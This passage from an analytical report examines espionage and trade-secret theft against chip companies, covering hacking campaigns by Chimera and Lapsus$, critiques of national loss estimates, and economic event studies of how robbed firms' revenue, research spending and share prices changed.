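The thieves in the court cases were mostly employees, and investigators could search their laptops and question their colleagues. Hackers who break into a company's network from another country rarely stand trial, so most of what the public knows about them comes from security companies, journalists and victims' brief statements.

### Chimera in Taiwan and the Netherlands

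The best-documented group is Chimera, named by the Taiwanese security company CyCraft. *Operation Chimera*, by CyCraft researchers Chen, Lin and Jiang (2020), describes the group's attacks in 2018 and 2019 on chip companies at Hsinchu Science Park. CyCraft investigated at least three companies, and feedback after its first paper raised the count to more than seven. The researchers call these firms "targeted" in one place and "compromised" in another, so it is unclear whether the hackers got into all of them.

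At one company the intrusion lasted from August 2018 to December 2019. The hackers came back about once a quarter to collect new data. A business partner whose network was connected to the victim's noticed odd activity and called in CyCraft.

The stolen files included product roadmaps, backups of engineers' work, chip settings and a guide to a software development kit, the tools customers use to write programs for a chip. A rival could use such files to plan or design a competing product, but they would be little help in running a factory. The researchers listed only some of the files, so the hackers may also have taken manufacturing data.

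Chen and colleagues attributed the attacks to one group because the methods were similar across victims. The hackers used simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China but not in Taiwan. They worked mostly on weekdays, from about 8.30 a.m. to 8.30 p.m. in the time zone that China and Taiwan share. They also used malware associated with Winnti, a group that other researchers link to China.

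These clues suggest that the hackers had a regular job, probably in China, but do not identify their employer. Hackers can also fake a language or borrow another group's malware. The researchers did not determine whether they had found business spies or a state operation, and Lyngaas (2020), in *Hacking group has hit Taiwan's prized semiconductor industry, Taiwanese firm says*, also reported that it was unclear who was responsible. The choice of victims is better evidence of the motive. One of the CyCraft researchers told Lyngaas that the group attacked the top company in a market segment, then its subsidiaries, competitors, partners and suppliers.

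Chimera also hacked NXP, a Dutch company that makes chips for cars and many other products. The hackers had access to its network from late 2017 to early 2020, according to van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years*. NXP discovered the breach only because the security company Fox-IT noticed connections from NXP's addresses while investigating a similar attack on the airline Transavia. The newspaper NRC revealed the details in 2023.

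Accounts of what the hackers took differ. Van Gerven reports that they transferred large amounts of sensitive data, but that nobody has specified which designs or software this included. *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023), an entry in a database kept by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, lists stolen chip designs and monitored employee communications, and names China as the suspected sponsor. Both accounts probably rest on NRC's investigation, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

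NXP (2021) told shareholders that it had discovered "a compromise of certain of our systems" in January 2020 and had suffered no material damage. It did not name the hackers or describe the data. According to SC Media's *NXP subjected to years-long hack*, the company later confirmed that it had lost intellectual property and said it had kept quiet because it saw little risk of anyone using the data to copy its designs.

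NXP knows better than any outsider how hard its chips are to copy, but it also had reasons to reassure its customers and investors. Whether a theft is "material" depends on its effect on the whole company, so a theft could ruin one product line without being material. A year after the discovery, it was also too soon to know whether a rival would eventually sell a chip based on the files.

The case also shows a limit to the theory that theft discourages research. NXP did not know about the theft until January 2020, so it could not have cut its research in response to it before then. If a competitor had used the files in those years, NXP would have seen lower sales and might have blamed ordinary competition.

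### Lapsus$ and Nvidia

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia. The group claimed to have about a terabyte of data, including chip schematics, and began publishing it when Nvidia did not meet its demands. Nvidia confirmed that the hackers had taken employees' login details and some proprietary information. The published material included source code for DLSS, Nvidia's software for improving the graphics in video games.

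The attack was unusually easy to attribute because the group boasted about it. The group publicly demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from some of its graphics cards and publish the code of its drivers, the software that connects a graphics card to a computer. In 2023 a London jury found that two British teenagers had taken part in the group's hacking.

Lapsus$ was not working for a chip company, but the Nvidia files it leaked could have helped any of Nvidia's rivals. Established competitors had good reason to avoid the files because using them would risk a lawsuit, while a company beyond the reach of American courts had less to fear. There is no public evidence that anyone used the files to build a chip.

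Nvidia's research spending more than doubled over the next three years, so the leak clearly did not stop the company from investing. But demand for AI accelerators soared in the same period and would have hidden any modest harm from the theft.

### The 2025 campaigns against Taiwan's chip industry

*Phish and Chips*, published in July 2025 by the American email security company Proofpoint, describes three groups that sent deceptive emails to people in or around Taiwan's chip industry between March and June that year. It calls all three groups Chinese state-sponsored.

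The first group posed as a graduate student looking for work and wrote to recruitment staff at companies that make, package and test chips, and at their suppliers. The second pretended to be an investment firm and approached analysts at large investment banks who study Taiwan's chip companies. The third tried to collect login details at one chip company, which it had also targeted the previous November. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state-sponsored cyberattacks target Taiwan semiconductor industry* reports that some of the operations were still going on when the findings were published.

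The evidence of state sponsorship is uneven. The first group used a program that Proofpoint had previously seen used only by a known Chinese state group, and both groups sent messages from hijacked Taiwanese university accounts. Proofpoint treated the two as separate because their other tools differed, and noted that Chinese hackers often share software. It linked the second group to China partly because one of the group's servers had a digital certificate that earlier Chinese operations had also used. It published no grounds for its attribution of the third group.

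Proofpoint did not report the theft of any chip secrets. It saw the second group, which targeted financial analysts, explore compromised computers and install remote-control software on the ones that interested the group. Analysts may know about a chip maker's orders, prices and expansion plans. That information could help a government decide which parts of its own industry to support, but an engineer would not learn from it how to raise a factory's yield.

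Proofpoint saw only sporadic attacks on the chip industry before March 2025. It thinks export controls have made China more eager to collect information about the industry, which is plausible. But it also says many established Chinese groups have switched from email to other ways of entering networks, while new groups have started using email. A company that monitors email could therefore see more attacks even if the total number stayed the same.

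### What the reports leave out

A security company can often establish which computers the hackers entered, when they were active and which files they packed up to send out. But it also has a commercial interest in making the threat look serious. CyCraft's presentation, for example, includes an advertisement for its results in a product test. Both CyCraft and Proofpoint did publish technical details that competitors can check, such as server addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Their accounts of the intrusions therefore deserve more trust than their conclusions about who ordered them.

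Investigators can normally trace stolen files only until they leave the victim's network. To show that a rival used them, an investigator would need access to the rival's files, engineers or chips, which a security company hired by the victim does not have. Even the hackers may not know where the files went. *Tall Tales* (2026) covers China-linked phishing whose targets include journalists, and was published by Citizen Lab, which does not sell security products. It suggests that one group may have worked under contract to get into email accounts while other groups handled the rest of the operation. If attacks on chip companies work in a similar way, identifying the hackers would not show who benefited.

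Counts of attacks are also unreliable. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that neither government would support the hacking of companies for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese state-backed groups fell from 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by mid-2016. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that the hackers might have become harder to detect. NXP's experience supports his warning, because a count made in 2018 would have missed the group inside its network.

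### Are insiders more damaging than hackers?

*From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) is a study of Chinese economic espionage, published in November 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. Tromblay, a former US intelligence analyst, concludes that insiders are the "most damaging vector". He counts employees as insiders if they leave with secrets, stay and keep passing them on, or help hackers get in. He uses "economic espionage" loosely, and also discusses US consultancies and Chinese subsidiaries that hire a victim's former staff.

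Tromblay argues from cases and does not compare the losses that insiders and hackers cause. He describes about a dozen thefts involving insiders or former staff and about half a dozen hacking campaigns, but he chose these examples, so little can be inferred from their proportions.

His main chip case concerns Avago, which made filters that sort radio signals in wireless devices. Wei Pang, an engineer there, and Hao Zhang, who worked for its competitor Skyworks, planned a filter factory in China. Tianjin University, which unlike Linwei Ding's start-up was clearly part of the Chinese state, formed a joint venture with them and helped them set up a shell company to hide where the technology came from. Avago found out when Pang's former boss visited a laboratory in Tianjin and recognised the company's technology. Zhang was arrested on returning to the United States in 2015, and a court convicted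 him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in 2020.

The table sets this case beside the main chip cases in the public record.

| Owner of the secrets | Who took them | Public evidence that someone used them |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | Engineers who joined UMC | UMC admitted using figures in draft design rules |
| Samsung | Employees who joined CXMT | Prosecutors report a 98.2% match with CXMT's material |
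| Avago | An engineer who moved to Tianjin | Former boss recognised the technology in the laboratory |
| Huawei | Employees who joined Zunpai | Police report 40 close matches in Zunpai's chip |
| TSMC | Engineers in touch with a Tokyo Electron employee | None, though investigators found secrets on a company drive |
| Google | Linwei Ding | None |
| NXP | Chimera | None |
| Taiwanese chip firms | Chimera | None |
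| Nvidia | Lapsus$ | None, though the group published some files |

Four of the six insider cases include some evidence that the stolen information was used, while none of the hacking cases does. The 2026 chip-theft verdicts described earlier, involving secrets from TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Google, also concerned insiders. These cases and the importance of tacit knowledge support Tromblay's conclusion.

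But the public record is bound to overrepresent theft by insiders. Insiders are easier to identify, and police can sometimes compare the new employer's product with the stolen files. A company that finds a hacker in its network may never learn who it was, and may prefer not to disclose the intrusion. NXP and one of CyCraft's clients learned of their intrusions through other companies, so there are probably victims that still do not know they were hacked. The 164 espionage cases that researchers have gathered to study the effect on victims have the same weakness, because they leave out thefts that never came to light.

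One hacking campaign can also reach many companies. Chimera attacked NXP and more than seven firms in Taiwan, and a campaign that Google disclosed in 2010 targeted several dozen companies, including Intel. Counting a campaign as one case, the same as a theft by one engineer, understates how many companies it reached.

Another reason to worry about insiders, according to Tromblay, is that an employee who stays in place can keep the recipient up to date, whereas files taken once become outdated. This is a good argument for chips, since process nodes follow one another quickly, but it applies equally to hackers who stay in a network. Chimera collected new data through quarterly visits for over a year.

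Tromblay is probably right that an insider who steals manufacturing secrets does more damage than a hacker. Of the companies that benefited from theft, CXMT shows the clearest signs of catching up, and it hired people who had run the stolen process. The argument is weaker for design files and source code, which are easier to reuse. Nobody has enough evidence to compare the total harm done by insiders and hackers.

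The two methods can also be combined. Tromblay describes an attack on a French aerospace company in which an employee in China infected its computers for Chinese intelligence officers, and the local IT security manager kept the officers informed of the company's investigation. A chip company could similarly hire engineers lawfully and then receive hacked files that those engineers understood. Outsiders would see the hiring, and perhaps the intrusion, but would have trouble connecting the two.

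## Surveys and national estimates of the loss

Many trade-secret thefts never become known, so a country's total loss cannot be found by adding up known cases. Researchers have instead borrowed figures from other kinds of crime, asked companies what they lost, or simulated the damage. The most widely cited estimate is that intellectual property theft costs the United States between $225 billion and $600 billion a year.

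### Where the $600 billion comes from

The figure comes from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group chaired by Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, and Jon Huntsman, a former ambassador to China. Craig Barrett, a former chief executive of Intel, was also a member. Its first report (IP Commission, 2013) put annual losses at "hundreds of billions of dollars", probably comparable to yearly American exports to Asia, which exceeded $300 billion. Its update (IP Commission, 2017) added together three kinds of infringement.

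| Kind of infringement | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | $29 billion | $41 billion | One-fifth of estimated sales of fakes |
| Pirated software | $18 billion | $18 billion | 0.1% of US national output |
| Trade-secret theft | $180 billion | $540 billion | 1% to 3% of US national output |
| Total | $227 billion | $599 billion | |

The commission guessed that one-fifth of counterfeit goods replaced a genuine sale, though it called the true share unknowable. It left patent infringement out of its estimate because it found no reliable data.

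Trade secrets make up 79% of the low total and 90% of the high one, so the estimate depends mainly on the range of 1% to 3%. The commission took that range from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and CREATe, a non-profit that advises companies on protecting intellectual property. CREATe's president explained the method to a US Senate subcommittee in the *Testimony of Pamela Passman* (2014). The researchers collected estimates of the size of other illicit activities, such as tax evasion, corruption, drug trafficking and software piracy, and assumed that trade-secret theft was on a similar scale. Four of their eight comparison figures fell between 1% and 3% of national output. The commission applied that range to the $18 trillion American economy.

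The commission also cited a US counterintelligence chief's estimate that hacking alone cost the country $400 billion a year. That figure is within the commission's range, but the range is so wide that the overlap is weak evidence for either estimate.

Others repeated the figures with fewer caveats, or none. By May 2018 the IP Commission (2018) was telling US trade officials that losses "likely" reached $600 billion, the top of its own range. A UK government research paper repeats the 1% to 3% estimate but warns that researchers understand relatively little about the economic effects of trade secrets. These repetitions add no evidence because they all rely on the same eight comparisons.

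### What critics say about the trade-secret share

The economist Scott Sumner examined the calculation in *How costly is Chinese IP theft?* (2018), a post on his blog, The Money Illusion. He asked why anyone should expect trade-secret theft to be as large as drug trafficking, and why the study compared it only with big illegal activities and not with smaller ones such as smuggling tropical birds. Software piracy, which he considered the closest comparison, had by far the smallest cost of the eight.

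Ciuriak and Ptashkina (2021), in *Trade Secrets*, make a similar criticism and add two tests of plausibility. The first is that the United States was spending about 2.5% of its output on R&D, so a loss of 3% would mean that thieves took more in a year than companies created. This test is weaker than it looks, because a thief can take the results of years of research at once, and the victim can lose more in sales than it spent on the research. Korean prosecutors, for example, put Samsung's lost revenue in 2024 alone at about three times the cost of developing the stolen process.

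The second test compares theft with court awards. American courts award victims about $100 million a year, which is 0.056% of the $180 billion estimate. Ciuriak and Ptashkina find it hard to believe that companies would spend money protecting their secrets and then let more than 99.9% of the losses go without legal redress. Court awards do miss many losses, because some victims don't know about the theft and others cannot reach a thief who lives abroad. The yearly figure can also be far below a single judgment, such as the $845 million that XTAL owed ASML. But for the estimate to be right, these gaps would have to explain losses 1,800 times as large as the awards.

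Ciuriak and Ptashkina base their own estimate on theft from shops. American retailers lose about 1.62% of their stock to shoplifters, dishonest employees and suppliers. Applying that rate to the $128.75 billion that foreign customers paid American companies for the use of intellectual property in 2019 gives a loss of about $2 billion, or 0.01% of national output.

This is another analogy, and it probably errs in the opposite direction. A shop can count its stock to find what is missing, but a chip maker still has the original after someone copies a file. Licence payments are also a poor measure of what thieves could take, because a company may never license its best manufacturing recipe. Sumner, who trusted none of the published studies, guessed that the losses were in the billions or even tens of billions of dollars, well below the commission's range but possibly well above $2 billion.

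### Asking companies what they lost

Surveys have the advantage of collecting information directly from the companies that were harmed. In 2011 the US International Trade Commission surveyed more than 5,000 American companies about the infringement of their intellectual property in China and the resulting losses. It extrapolated the answers to a national loss of $48.2 billion in 2009, within a range of $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion. The range was wide because many companies could not calculate their losses. About three-quarters of the total was lost sales, and the survey included counterfeit goods and pirated films, so the total is of little use for estimating losses from stolen manufacturing secrets. Companies may also overstate lost sales if they assume that everyone who bought a copy would have paid for the original.

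Two German surveys produced very different figures because they asked different questions. RFBerlin, an economic research institute, reported in June 2025 that about one in ten German firms had been the target of industrial espionage (Aster, 2025, *One in Ten German Firms Targeted by Industrial Espionage*). It put the share that fell victim at 9%. Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, surveyed 1,003 firms the year before and found that 81% had suffered at least one incident of data theft, espionage or sabotage in the previous 12 months. Firms blamed foreign intelligence services for only a fifth of those incidents.

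Bitkom extrapolated its survey answers to a national loss of €266.6 billion, about 6% of Germany's output and twice the highest share in the PwC study. Such extrapolation can be very inaccurate because a few companies suffer most of the damage. If researchers question 1,000 firms out of 300,000, each answer stands for 300 firms, so a single firm that reports a loss of €100 million adds €30 billion to the national total. A small number of companies own the most valuable chip secrets, and a random sample would probably include none of them. A survey could therefore exaggerate the national loss and miss the chip industry's share altogether.

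The IP Commission's first report explains why companies might hide losses. Disclosing a theft can hurt the share price and the reputation of managers. Naming the thief can cause trouble in an important market, and some companies write off the loss as a cost of doing business there. ASML's chief executive had the same market reason for caution when he played down the link between the XTAL case and China. An anonymous questionnaire reduces these worries, but it also lets a company exaggerate without consequence, perhaps in the hope of government help. Bitkom's members include companies that sell security products, and these companies benefit when other firms think the danger is great.

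### Australia's count of the cost of espionage

The Australian Institute of Criminology's *The cost of espionage* (2025) estimates that espionage cost Australia at least A$12.5 billion in the 2023–24 financial year. Morgan and Voce, who wrote it for ASIO, the country's domestic intelligence agency, counted only theft by or for a foreign state, so theft for a private competitor such as Tokyo Electron would not be included.

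The value of stolen information makes up less than half of the A$12.5 billion. Even at the top of their ranges, the direct losses that Morgan and Voce itemise come to about A$4.1 billion. The other A$8.4 billion or so covers security, investigations, screening and other precautions, as well as attacks on federal agencies that they did not itemise. Hackers' theft of secrets and other intellectual property from businesses accounts for up to A$1.9 billion.

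Morgan and Voce used existing sources to estimate the damage from hacking, excluding the value of the stolen information. They took the share of Australian businesses reporting security incidents from an official survey, and used a report by Verizon, an American telecoms company, to judge how many of those incidents were espionage. They took the cost per incident from Bitkom's German survey for medium-sized firms and from IBM for large ones, so any error in the German survey carries over into the Australian estimate.

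Some steps in these estimates rely on expert judgement. Morgan and Voce's advisers thought that 2% of malicious insider cases were connected with espionage, which gave a cost to businesses of up to A$324.8 million. An assumption of 4% would have doubled that figure.

Morgan and Voce consider their total an underestimate because spies avoid detection and some damage takes years to appear. They are probably right about direct losses, although ASIO, which funded the study, also wanted to raise awareness of the threat. The study groups chips with the rest of manufacturing, and Australia makes few chips anyway.

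### A model of how theft moves investment

A different approach is to ask how theft changes where people invest. Friedman, Mack-Crane and Hammond (2013) of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, did this in *Cyber-enabled Competitive Data Theft*. Their simulated economy has five industries: chemicals, pharmaceuticals, finance, consumer electronics and semiconductors. Each one produces according to a standard formula:

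output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

A is productivity, K is capital, L is labour and α is the weight of capital in production. The industries start out identical except for a harm score, from 1 to 10, for how badly data theft would hurt them. Friedman and colleagues chose the scores by judgement, after studying known thefts and interviewing more than a dozen industry experts.

Theft hits every industry at the same time, early in the simulation. The model divides each harm score by a scaling factor and permanently cuts the industry's productivity growth accordingly. Investors then divide new money among the industries so that an extra dollar earns the same return in each. If α is one-third and theft has left one industry's productivity 10% below another's, equal returns would leave the damaged industry with about 15% less capital. Its output would also be about 15% lower, because it loses investment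 as well as productivity.

The results depend heavily on the scaling factor. Friedman and colleagues had no evidence for its size, so they tried several values. If thieves take all kinds of data and the factor is 1, all five industries shrink to nothing. With a larger factor, which weakens the harm, some or all of them grow. The model's design ensures that industries with higher harm scores always do worse.

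Friedman and colleagues rated semiconductors as less vulnerable than other industries, partly because chip factories are so expensive and China's chip industry was still immature after more than a decade of heavy investment. Factories are still expensive, but the second reason has weakened since 2013, at least for standard memory, which China's CXMT now produces on a large scale.

They also simulated tougher international enforcement of trade-secret law. Semiconductors gained the most, on the assumption that engineers could examine a rival's chip and recognise stolen designs and processes. That assumption is reasonable for circuit layouts but doubtful for furnace settings, which leave much less trace in the finished chip.

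The model cannot be used to test whether theft discourages investment, because it assumes that theft lowers growth. Companies in the model never respond to theft by trying harder to regain their lead, as they might under the escape-competition theory. However, money that leaves one industry in the model can go to another in the same country. If theft hurts chemical companies more than chip makers, chip makers might attract more investment.

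### Why a total loss does not show the effect on investment

The Brookings model treats semiconductors separately, but it does not estimate actual losses. The national estimates don't isolate chips. The PwC study starts its calculation with the whole economy, so nobody can trace part of the $180 billion to a particular industry.

Even the value of one stolen secret is hard to establish. *What's It Worth to Keep a Secret?*, by Reid, Searle and Vishnubhakat, examines how American criminal cases value trade secrets and finds little consensus on method. Valuations based on research costs, the thief's savings or the victim's lost sales can differ widely, as they did for Micron's and Samsung's secrets.

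Johansmeyer (2025), in *Insuring the Unseen*, points out that a theft costs the victim money even if the thief cannot use the secret. The company still has to find out what is missing, repair its systems and perhaps change its plans. These costs are easier to measure than a lost technical lead. Cyber insurance may cover some of them, but generally not the lost value of the secret.

A loss estimate also mixes harm to a company with harm to its country. If a start-up steals a design from a larger firm in the same country, as Zunpai did from Huawei, much of the victim's loss may be another domestic firm's gain. The country's chip development suffers only if the theft leads companies to develop less, and a company can lose a great deal of money and still invest in its next product.

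The IP Commission argues that theft discourages American companies from investing in new technology, but its totals leave this effect out. In the earlier worked example, a perfect estimate of losses from theft would include the $6 billion of income that the chip maker lost, but not the $12.5 billion project that a 7% risk of theft was enough to stop, because the company never developed the process and so had nothing to steal.

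## Statistical studies of firms that were robbed

Event studies compare victims with similar firms over time, so they can measure how firms respond to theft, which the loss estimates leave out. In the most complete one, Kao and Tadepalli report that a victim's revenue and research spending both fall by about 40% within five years. By contrast, Searle and Vivian (2021) found in *Surprisingly Small* that the average victim's share price hardly moves when the public learns of the theft. The first result gives a government much more reason to worry about its chip industry than the second.

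### Building the comparison

Kao and Tadepalli gathered 164 attempts to steal secrets from firms, using US court records, Justice Department press releases, lists compiled by journalists and legal scholars, and announcements by security companies. They left out cases where thieves took only customer data. In 126 cases the information reached the person or organisation it was meant for. The other 38 attempts failed, usually because someone caught the thief in time. Kao and Tadepalli attribute 129 of the 164 attempts to China. Thieves targeted the semiconductor industry 10 times, more than any other industry. Plastics came next, with six.

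Court papers often don't name the victim, so the two economists sometimes worked out the firm's name from a suspect's LinkedIn profile. They identified 142 firms, of which 108 had at some point been listed on a stock exchange or belonged to a listed company. For these firms, and for others in the same or neighbouring industries, they collected annual accounts from 1995 to 2024. More than half of the thefts were from one of the three largest listed firms in a narrowly defined industry.

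Their event study estimates this equation:

y(i,t) = Σ γ(k) × D(i,t,k) + α(i) + α(j,t) + ε(i,t), summed over k from −4 to 10

Here y(i,t) is the logarithm of firm i's revenue, or of its research spending, in year t. D(i,t,k) equals 1 if year t is k years after the theft from firm i began, and 0 otherwise, so it is always 0 for a firm with no known theft. The constant α(i) accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as size. The constant α(j,t) accounts for anything that affected all of industry j in year t, such as a slump in demand for chips, and ε(i,t) is the part of y(i,t) that the equation does not explain.

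Each coefficient γ(k) measures how far the victim had moved away from its industry k years after the theft began, relative to a baseline year. The coefficients were close to zero before the theft, so victims were not already falling behind. A coefficient of −0.51 means a 40% fall, because e^(−0.51) is about 0.6.

This is a fall relative to the industry. If a victim's sales grew by 50% over five years while its industry's grew by 150%, the measured fall would be 40%, since 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6. A firm could double its research spending, as Nvidia did after the Lapsus$ attack, and still show a fall if its rivals' spending grew faster.

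When thieves targeted a firm several times, only the first theft counts, so the coefficients for later periods may include damage from later thefts. This matters for chip firms because they are attacked often.

### Successful and failed thefts

Revenue fell quickly after a successful theft and stayed down for the rest of the period studied. Research spending eventually fell by a similar amount, but more slowly and less consistently across firms. To check whether theft caused the decline, Kao and Tadepalli ran the same comparison on the failed attempts. The table converts their estimates into percentages, which are smaller than 40% because they average over all the years after the theft, including the early ones when little had changed.

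| | After a successful theft | After a failed theft | Probability of so large a gap if the true effects were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −24% | −5% | 0.3% |
| Research spending | −16% | about 0% | 27% |
| Total assets | −15% | −2% | 18% |
| Intangible assets | −31% | −4% | 8% |

The gap in revenue between firms that suffered successful thefts and those where the theft failed is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap in research quite likely is. The estimated change in research after failed thefts is close to zero, but its margin of error runs from a 22% fall to a 28% rise, so research might have fallen just as much at firms that lost nothing. The 16% fall after successful thefts is not statistically distinguishable from zero either. Kao and Tadepalli point out that research falls late, so an average that includes the early years understates the eventual drop. That is reasonable,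 but the finding on research, which is the most relevant to chip development, still has weaker support than the finding on revenue.

The revenue result also has a weakness. If the estimates for the two groups were independent, their separate margins of error would put the probability nearer 11%. Errors in the two estimates can move together when researchers compare both groups with the same firms, but they would have to be strongly correlated to produce the 0.3% figure.

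The check also assumes that firms whose thieves succeeded would otherwise have done as well as firms whose thieves failed. A firm with poor security might be badly run in other ways and heading for trouble. The economists acknowledge this, but argue that a theft's success often depends on luck, such as whether someone catches an employee before the files leave. They found no statistically significant differences between the groups before the thefts, but with so few firms, a real difference could easily go undetected. Gross margins, the share of sales left after production costs, averaged 41% at the firms that lost secrets and 52% at the others.

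The estimates fit better with firms cutting research because they shrank than because they came to see it as less worthwhile. In the table's averages, sales fall by more than research spending does, so the typical victim would spend about a tenth more on research per dollar of sales than before. Victims' profit margins also show no clear change, although a rival with the same technology should force prices down. Kao and Tadepalli think stronger competition discouraged innovation, but a firm that pays for research out of its earnings would also cut back when sales fell, even if it still thought research worthwhile.

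### Which victims lost most, and where chips fit

When Kao and Tadepalli divided the thefts by the damages that victims claimed, they found a fall in revenue only in the half with the larger claims. The loss of revenue was also greater in industries that spend less on research. They suggest that methods become obsolete more slowly in those industries, so a stolen one keeps its value longer. They also acknowledge other possible explanations, such as thinner margins in mature industries.

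The third division was by industry concentration, which economists measure by squaring each firm's market share and adding the squares. A market split 70:20:10 scores 0.54, while one with ten equal firms scores 0.10. Revenue fell in both kinds of industry, but research spending fell only in the unconcentrated ones. Leading firms in concentrated industries probably earned enough to keep paying for research after losing sales.

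These results have conflicting implications for chip firms. Their secrets can be extremely valuable, and the lowest official estimate for Micron's was $400 million. That suggests large losses from theft, but chip firms also spend heavily on research, which suggests smaller ones. A few firms dominate the leading edge, so research there should continue after a theft. A firm like TSMC or Nvidia might lose some sales but keep developing the next generation of technology.

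The predicted outcome is worse for makers of older or simpler chips, who have many competitors and less money for research. DRAM makers are harder to classify because a handful of firms make most DRAM, but buyers care mainly about price.

This assumes that industry averages hold for each part of the chip industry. The data put semiconductors and related devices in one category, from AI accelerators to cheap power switches, so a market that looks concentrated to Nvidia's customers may look crowded in the data. It is unclear which half the chip industry fell into. Each half also contains only about 40 firms whose secrets reached a beneficiary, so a few unusual cases could change the pattern.

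### The fall in American exports

A victim's loss matters less to its country if other domestic firms pick up the sales. Kao and Tadepalli found no clear gain or loss among the victim's competitors in the same industry. They also compared American exports of the kinds of goods that victims sold with exports of closely related goods that thieves had not targeted. Ten years after the first theft, exports of the targeted goods were 40% lower than the comparison implied. An earlier draft of the paper put the fall at 60%, so the estimate is sensitive to how it is calculated.

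The economists call the effect surprisingly large. They attribute it partly to the size of the victims, since a few very large firms account for much of a country's exports, and partly to repeated thefts from the same industries. American exports did not fall after failed thefts, which supports their interpretation.

The comparison between successful and failed thefts is unreliable for China. Chinese exports fell temporarily after successful thefts but rose after failed ones. Chinese firms gained nothing from the failed thefts, so China was probably already expanding in the industries that attracted thieves. Kao and Tadepalli infer that the true effect of theft on Chinese exports was even more negative than their estimate, but it is hard to see why stealing a technology would reduce a country's exports. There were also only 26 failed Chinese attempts, and a third of the product categories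 in that group also appear among the successful thefts.

If neither China's exporters nor the victims' domestic rivals gained, then either someone else took the victims' lost sales or no one did. Worldwide exports of the targeted goods fell by about 10%. Chinese buyers may have switched to domestic suppliers, whose sales at home would not appear in trade figures. That switch could explain a fall in the victims' sales to China, but their sales inside the United States fell by about as much. Many American rivals might each have gained too little for the method to detect. Otherwise, the missing sales are a reason to suspect that something besides theft was hurting the victims.

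Exports are an especially poor measure for AI chips. When TSMC makes an Nvidia processor in Taiwan and ships it to a customer in Europe, the sale does not count as an American export of goods, even though an American firm designed the chip and earns most of the profit. If a chip company moves a factory from Texas to Malaysia, American exports fall without any theft.

### How victims behaved afterwards

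Kao and Tadepalli found little sign that firms became more guarded after losing secrets. Victims became 20% to 30% less likely to file any patents in a given year, but they filed at least as many patents per dollar of research spending as before. That suggests they were doing less research, not hiding more of it. However, patents follow research by a year or more, so the ratio of patents to spending rises for a while whenever a firm cuts its research budget. Victims also continued to patent with inventors living in China, and Chinese firms cited their patents as often as before.

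Robbed firms also did not hire fewer Chinese scientists and engineers, judging by US work permits for foreign graduates of American universities. LinkedIn data were less clear. Five years after a theft, the number of scientists with names that a computer program classed as Asian had fallen by 50%, compared with 30% for other scientists, a difference that could just about be due to chance. The economists think Asian scientists left for better job offers, since employees' reviews of the firms showed no sign of a less welcoming workplace. They acknowledge that reviews would not reveal whether a firm was quietly declining to hire people.

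Victims did not leave China or sell in fewer countries. Their executives barely mentioned theft to investors. The economists used a language model to compare 16,350 features of speech in earnings calls after successful and failed thefts. Only two differed significantly, and one was the use of the word "while".

Kao and Tadepalli offer several reasons why robbed firms appeared to react so little. Managers may want to reassure shareholders or protect their own careers, or they may believe their lead is safe. Firms may also have already known the risk and planned for it. The two economists doubt that victims responded in ways that their data did not capture, such as by tightening control of internal files. That doubt seems misplaced for chip makers, because the most valuable manufacturing secrets are not in patents. TSMC's internal controls, for example, would not show up in hiring permits or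 patent records.

*Corporate Innovation in the Age of Cyber Threats*, by Gabriele Lattanzio and Yue Ma on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a study of American companies exposed to theft, whether or not they had suffered one. Lattanzio and Ma measured each company's exposure to hacking by how much its annual report said about cybersecurity. Companies that said more did not spend less on research, but they earned a lower return on that spending and filed more patents, and simpler ones. Lattanzio and Ma think these companies turned to patents because they no longer trusted secrecy, and that publication then made it easier for competitors to follow them.

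This is some evidence about the effect of fearing theft rather than suffering it. But a company may write about cybersecurity because it holds customers' credit card numbers, and chip makers are less able to switch to patents, which are poorly suited to protecting process recipes.

### What happened to share prices

Searle and Vivian did a different kind of event study, examining 103 occasions between 1996 and 2020 when the public learned that a listed company was the victim in a federal trade-secret prosecution. They used the months before the news to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market, then measured the abnormal return, which is the difference between the actual and expected change in the share price. For example, if the market rises 1%, a share that usually moves 1.2 times as much should rise 1.2%. If the share falls 2% instead, its abnormal return is −3.2%.

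From five trading days before the news to five days after, the firms' shares lost an average of between 0.04% and 0.15% relative to their expected return, depending on how that return was calculated. The loss was not statistically significant, and longer and shorter periods gave similar results. Searle wrote on the intellectual property blog The IPKat (2021) that the market "shrugs". An earlier study of only 11 cases had found a loss of 0.89% on the day of the news.

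Some groups lost more than the average, as these results from one of their models show.

| Group of victims | Number of events | Abnormal return over 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 103 | −0.05% |
| A foreign party stood to benefit | 53 | −0.3% |
| Research spending at least 10% of sales | 37 | −1.2% |
| Secrets worth about $12 million or more | 28 | −2.4% |
| Thief came from outside the company | 22 | −2.3% |
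| A company was among the defendants | 7 | −6.3% |

Only the result for corporate defendants held up across the tests, and it depends on seven cases. The ranking still makes sense, because a company can use a stolen secret sooner than an individual can. A theft like the one from Micron, which involved valuable secrets and two corporate defendants, belongs among the more costly ones.

Two studies seem to disagree about research-heavy firms. Kao and Tadepalli found smaller losses of revenue in research-heavy industries, while Searle and Vivian found larger losses of share value at research-heavy firms. Investors may have been worried about future products, which would take years to affect revenue. But the share-price difference is small and statistically significant in only some tests, so the studies may not conflict.

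Other news can easily hide the effect of a theft on a firm's share price. The shares of AMSC, an American maker of wind-turbine technology, fell 15% over the 11 days around the news that its Chinese customer Sinovel had obtained its source code. But Sinovel accounted for three-quarters of AMSC's sales and had stopped accepting deliveries five months earlier, so investors were also reacting to the loss of a customer. Apple's shares rose 6% around the news of one theft because they were recovering from a disappointing sales forecast.

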